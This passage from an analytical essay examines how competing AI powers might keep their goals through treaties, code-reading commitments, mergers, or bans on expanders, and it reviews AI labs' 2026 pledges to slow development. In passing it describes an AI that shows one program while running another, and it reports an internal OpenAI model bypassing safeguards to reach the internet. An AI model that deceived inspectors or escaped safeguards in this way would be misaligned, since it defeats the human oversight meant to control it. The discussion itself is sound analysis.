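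Inspectors also make mistakes. If they raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of rounds, and the parties answer any alarm by racing for ever, the agreement has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 rounds. In the ordinary game, the parties can solve this problem by forgiving an occasional offence, but forgiveness is much more dangerous if one offence can win permanent dominance.

Bostrom described a moral code that could spread without a formal agreement. The code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. If enough agents follow it and can tell who is complying, outsiders do better by joining, until eventually everybody has joined. Suppose that following the code takes 2 units of effort a round, and that good treatment by others is worth 10 units if everybody follows it and proportionately less if fewer do. Joining is then worthwhile once a fifth of the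 population has joined. Below that point, each follower gives up more than it gets back, and the code dies out.

Agents with almost any final goal could join the agreement for selfish reasons, and its code would then govern their conduct without changing what they want. This makes the agreement an attractive way to preserve many goals at once, but it also means that members will leave if the benefits shrink. The mechanism does not favour good codes, since a code that required its followers to enslave outsiders might spread in the same way.

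A party can also promise to hold back only if the others do. Computer programs can make such conditional promises with unusual precision if each can read the other's code. A program can't simply run its opponent to see what it will do, because the opponent may run it in turn, and the two would never finish. Yudkowsky and several co-authors studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them, and two such programs do cooperate. A commenter on Millidge's talk cited this work as a reason to expect several advanced AIs to look like one agent to humans, much as the people of a town must look like one agent to a wild animal that wanders in. But the proof is useful only if the program a party shows controls what that party does. A government has no such program, and an AI might show one program and run another.

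All these arrangements have to survive changes that nobody foresaw when the parties agreed to them. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview for Forethought's podcast, Carlsmith said that if rational powers can make lasting commitments while there are still several of them, it more or less follows that they will strike a grand bargain, but he did not think it at all obvious that such commitments are technically possible. People who believe they are possible usually picture a civilisation that has already invented everything, whereas the powers that most need a treaty would have to sign it long before then.

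### Merging instead of bargaining

Two AIs might avoid the problem of trust by building a single successor that serves a mix of their goals and handing everything over to it. Millidge suggested that an AI would join such a "super-mind" only if the shared values appealed to it, so few would join a mind devoted to paperclips. A commenter corrected him by pointing out that an agent that wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power could accept a merged mind that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples, because both sides might do better than if they fought.

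The details of the mix matter more than the percentages suggest. If *P* is the number of paperclips and *S* the number of staples, the merged mind might try to maximise

0.99 × *P* + 0.01 × *S*

If a gram of steel makes one paperclip or one staple, this mind will never make a staple, because a gram used for paperclips always scores 99 times as much. The weaker partner would have traded its independence for nothing. It should ask for a formula in which each extra staple counts for less than the one before. A mind that maximises

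0.99 × ln *P* + 0.01 × ln *S*

uses exactly 1 per cent of its steel for staples. A plain rule reserving 1 per cent of the steel would do the same job.

A merger of this kind stops selection between the two goals. The staple-lover no longer has to reinvest as fast as its partner, because neither has separate property that could outgrow the other's. But the weights reflect how strong each was when they merged, so competition before the merger still affects the result. An agent that expects to be stronger next year has a reason to delay the merger, and every agent has a reason to grow as fast as it can before merging.

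Millidge thought that merging could remove the main limit on the size of empires. A pharaoh who wanted to conquer a distant province had to send a general, who might then try to take the throne. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. But contact is slow over interstellar distances. A mind spread between Earth and Alpha Centauri, more than four light-years away, would take years to complete a thought, so the colony would have to think for itself and might drift away from the original. The speed of this drift would then limit how far one set of goals could spread.

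Merged minds might also separate again. Slime mould cells gather into a single body to reproduce and then disperse, and Millidge imagined minds that did something similar. If they took their resources with them, selection among them would start again.

### Races that everyone regrets, and a party that enjoys one

In an ordinary arms race, both sides buy weapons with money they would rather spend on something else. Carlsmith considered this a serious problem in practice but a fairly easy one in theory, because neither side wants the race. Better ways of bargaining, making commitments and understanding one another should help.

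In the game above, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each side and a mutual race only 1. A pure expander might reverse these values, because it wants to race. The usual threat to restart the race after any breach would then give it a reason to breach the agreement. Carlsmith has compared cooperating with such an agent to cooperating with a leopard.

Some bargains with an expander are still possible. If it would probably lose a war, it might accept a province and leave everyone else alone. But it would put all its resources into growth, while its neighbours would consume some of theirs. An expander that starts with a tenth of all resources and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest catches up with them after about 220 years. To keep the peace for longer, the treaty would have to limit the expander's growth, which is the only thing it wants.

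Carlsmith therefore thought the others must either prevent such agents from arising or stop them before they gain a lead too large to overcome. That could require rules about who may reproduce and how fast, where anyone may settle, and how many weapons they may build. How strict the rules must be depends on how often expanders would arise without them.

Even rare accidents add up in a large civilisation. If each of a million settlements has a one in a million chance per century of producing an expander, the chance that at least one appears in a given century is about 63 per cent. The authorities would have some time to respond, because an expander that began with a millionth of everyone else's resources and doubled its relative size every year would need about 20 years to match them. But a probe that had left at nearly the speed of light might be impossible to catch, so limits on settlement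 would have to be in force before the first launch.

A ban on expanders also needs a definition of "expander". Carlsmith regretted calling them locusts, because the word makes them sound like pests, and he was uneasy about dividing civilisation into "us" and "them". He thought agents vary in how much they value growth or power for its own sake, and he wanted any grand bargain to include as many agents as possible. Whoever decides which agents count as expanders can also use the ban against any rival that is growing quickly, and a rival that fears this has a reason to arm itself.

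### A singleton by treaty?

An order that could enforce such a ban everywhere would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. So rival powers can escape selection without one conquering the rest, but only by forming a singleton together.

Under an agreement among rival powers, the members can keep their own armed forces or hand them to a central body. If they keep them, no central official can change the goals of the whole order by command, but a member can use its forces to break the treaty. Handing them over makes a breach less likely but increases the danger if the central body adopts bad goals. The members can choose how to balance these two risks, but they cannot eliminate both.

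Carlsmith worried about how far enforcement might have to go, because competition can arise wherever things vary and some variants spread more than others, including among ideas and inside institutions. To stop all of it, an authority would need what he called "a kind of fractal totalitarianism", with control at every scale. He doubted that such control would be necessary. Existing economies already forbid some ways of competing, such as violence, and allow many others.

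He also worried that a society that suppressed competition might stagnate and keep its present mistakes forever. He thought present morality was confused and badly applied, and hoped future people would reach conclusions that people today would find uncomfortable. But reaching such conclusions has depended partly on competition between ideas and ways of life, so a treaty that completely protected today's goals would also prevent people from improving them.

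How much control is worth accepting depends on how bad the alternative would be. Carlsmith pictured a universe that would at least contain very powerful minds, rather than just grey slime, because successful expanders would have to build excellent spaceships and understand nature extremely well. But nobody knows whether those minds would be conscious, and he found little comfort in a universe full of intricate machines.

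### Millidge's case for competition

Millidge wondered whether it is necessary to escape competition. In his December 2025 talk, he argued that competition among roughly equal agents tends to produce cooperation, and that many human values began as ways of making cooperation work. If so, a world of many competing AIs might develop something like friendship and justice without a singleton or a treaty.

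Millidge began with plankton, which live in water that is much the same everywhere and compete fiercely for light. Even so, no single species has replaced the others. An organism has a limited supply of energy, so it cannot be the best at everything. Each species also creates niches for others. And when one species becomes very common, the rest gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compared this to weaker powers forming a coalition against the strongest.

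The plankton show that ruthless competition need not make everything the same, but not that it preserves anything worth valuing. For an example of values surviving competition, Millidge turned to people and other social animals. A group that cooperates usually beats individuals who fight one another, so affection and kindness can help those who feel them survive. Anger makes people punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it makes people resist anyone who becomes too powerful to need their cooperation. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as duty and honour, and into liberalism, which lets people who disagree about almost everything work together.

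Millidge set out six conditions for this to happen. The agents need roughly equal power, or the strongest can give orders. They must have something to gain from dealing with one another. Cheating has to be possible, but the others must be able to detect and punish it. Agents also need to remember how others behaved, and to communicate well enough to plan together. Finally, they must be unable to calculate the best move in every situation. People follow a rule against stealing partly because they cannot work out each time whether a theft would benefit them.

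AIs might not meet most of these conditions for cooperation. One system could become far more capable than the others. Two AIs that each had a single goal, such as making paperclips or making staplers, might have much less to trade than two people, who each want many things. If AIs could read one another's minds perfectly, cheating would disappear, and they would no longer need the values that restrain it. If they could merge, there might be no separate agents left to cooperate. An AI with enough computing power could calculate the best moment for every betrayal, so it would have no use for a general rule against betrayal. Memory and communication are the exceptions, since AIs should be better at both than people.

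The first condition may be less fragile than it looks. Millidge distinguished being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all rivals combined. Suppose one of 100 equal powers begins to grow one percentage point a year faster than the others. It becomes the strongest almost at once, but it needs about 460 years to match the other 99 combined, and they can unite against it in the meantime. If it grows ten points faster, they have only about 46 years.

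A critic in the discussion of the talk distinguished agents that care about a friend for the friend's own sake from agents that act like friends because it benefits them. The distinction weakens Millidge's conclusion. People easily abandon useful habits when they no longer need them, as a child stops asking his parents for rides once he can drive. If AIs cooperate only out of habit or calculation, they will stop when circumstances change, and the critic did not regard such cooperation as friendship. He thought that no natural force, including competition, reliably produces goodness. Millidge largely agreed, but replied that competition can produce it and did so in humans.

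In Carlsmith's parable about this kind of argument, a small fish creates a middle-sized fish, which is delighted with the process that created it. The middle-sized fish then has to decide whether to create a big fish that will eat it. It can be glad that the process went this far and still want it to stop. Other commenters on Millidge's talk made a similar point from history. People have learned to cooperate with others of similar power, but they have treated weaker animals very differently. A society of AIs might likewise be full of trust and loyalty and still have no place for humans.

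Millidge's argument answers Land's prediction better than it answers the question of whether an agent can keep a particular goal. If he is right, competition does not turn every agent into a pure expander, and the survivors may be rather likeable. But competition would still have determined their values, and kindness among its successors would not fulfil a paperclip maximiser's goal. Millidge also suspected that his world of many minds might not last, because joining the largest super-mind could become more attractive than staying outside it. He saw no way out of a singleton once one had formed.

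### Pledges to slow down

AI developers offer a small, current example of commitments made under competition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The original pledge was a one-sided promise to hold back, which is like always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

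By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a slowdown across the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that safety work needed time to catch up with the models' capabilities, and warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry regulate the pace together, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost at once that the pace had to slow.

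Both companies have since held back to some extent. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, and that the company said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

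Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead at the frontier, and a delay that a company can withstand today might ruin it if AI starts to speed up its own development.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check what it gave up. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see when training starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the company decides what counts. The newsletter accepts that the schedule probably moved, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It is harsher about an earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, which it called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

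A treaty needs a limit that all its members measure in the same way, which is also a problem for OpenAI's proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people. The company wants common standards so that careful developers do not lose to careless ones. It suggests tracking a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text. But UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the outlet's article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

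The companies may not be legally free to make a private agreement. The same article says that rivals who agree to slow down could be accused of forming a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman about the need for a slowdown. Nvidia makes its money by selling chips to the competing companies, so it has less reason than they do to want one.

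In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now asks for legislation. Diario TI reports that he thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He wants regulators to be able to block training or release, and proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to advance the next one. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is roughly what one would expect from the repeated game, where a company will make a modest sacrifice alone but wants its rivals restrained before making a larger one.

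A national law would not bind foreign rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example encourages others to copy its speed as well as its precautions.

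These pledges cover pace and safety but do not commit any company or AI to a final goal. Even if every developer kept them, each could still train its systems to pursue whatever goals it chose, and those systems could later compete. An agreement about goals would need inspectors who could find out which goals an AI pursues for their own sake, and nobody can yet do that reliably.
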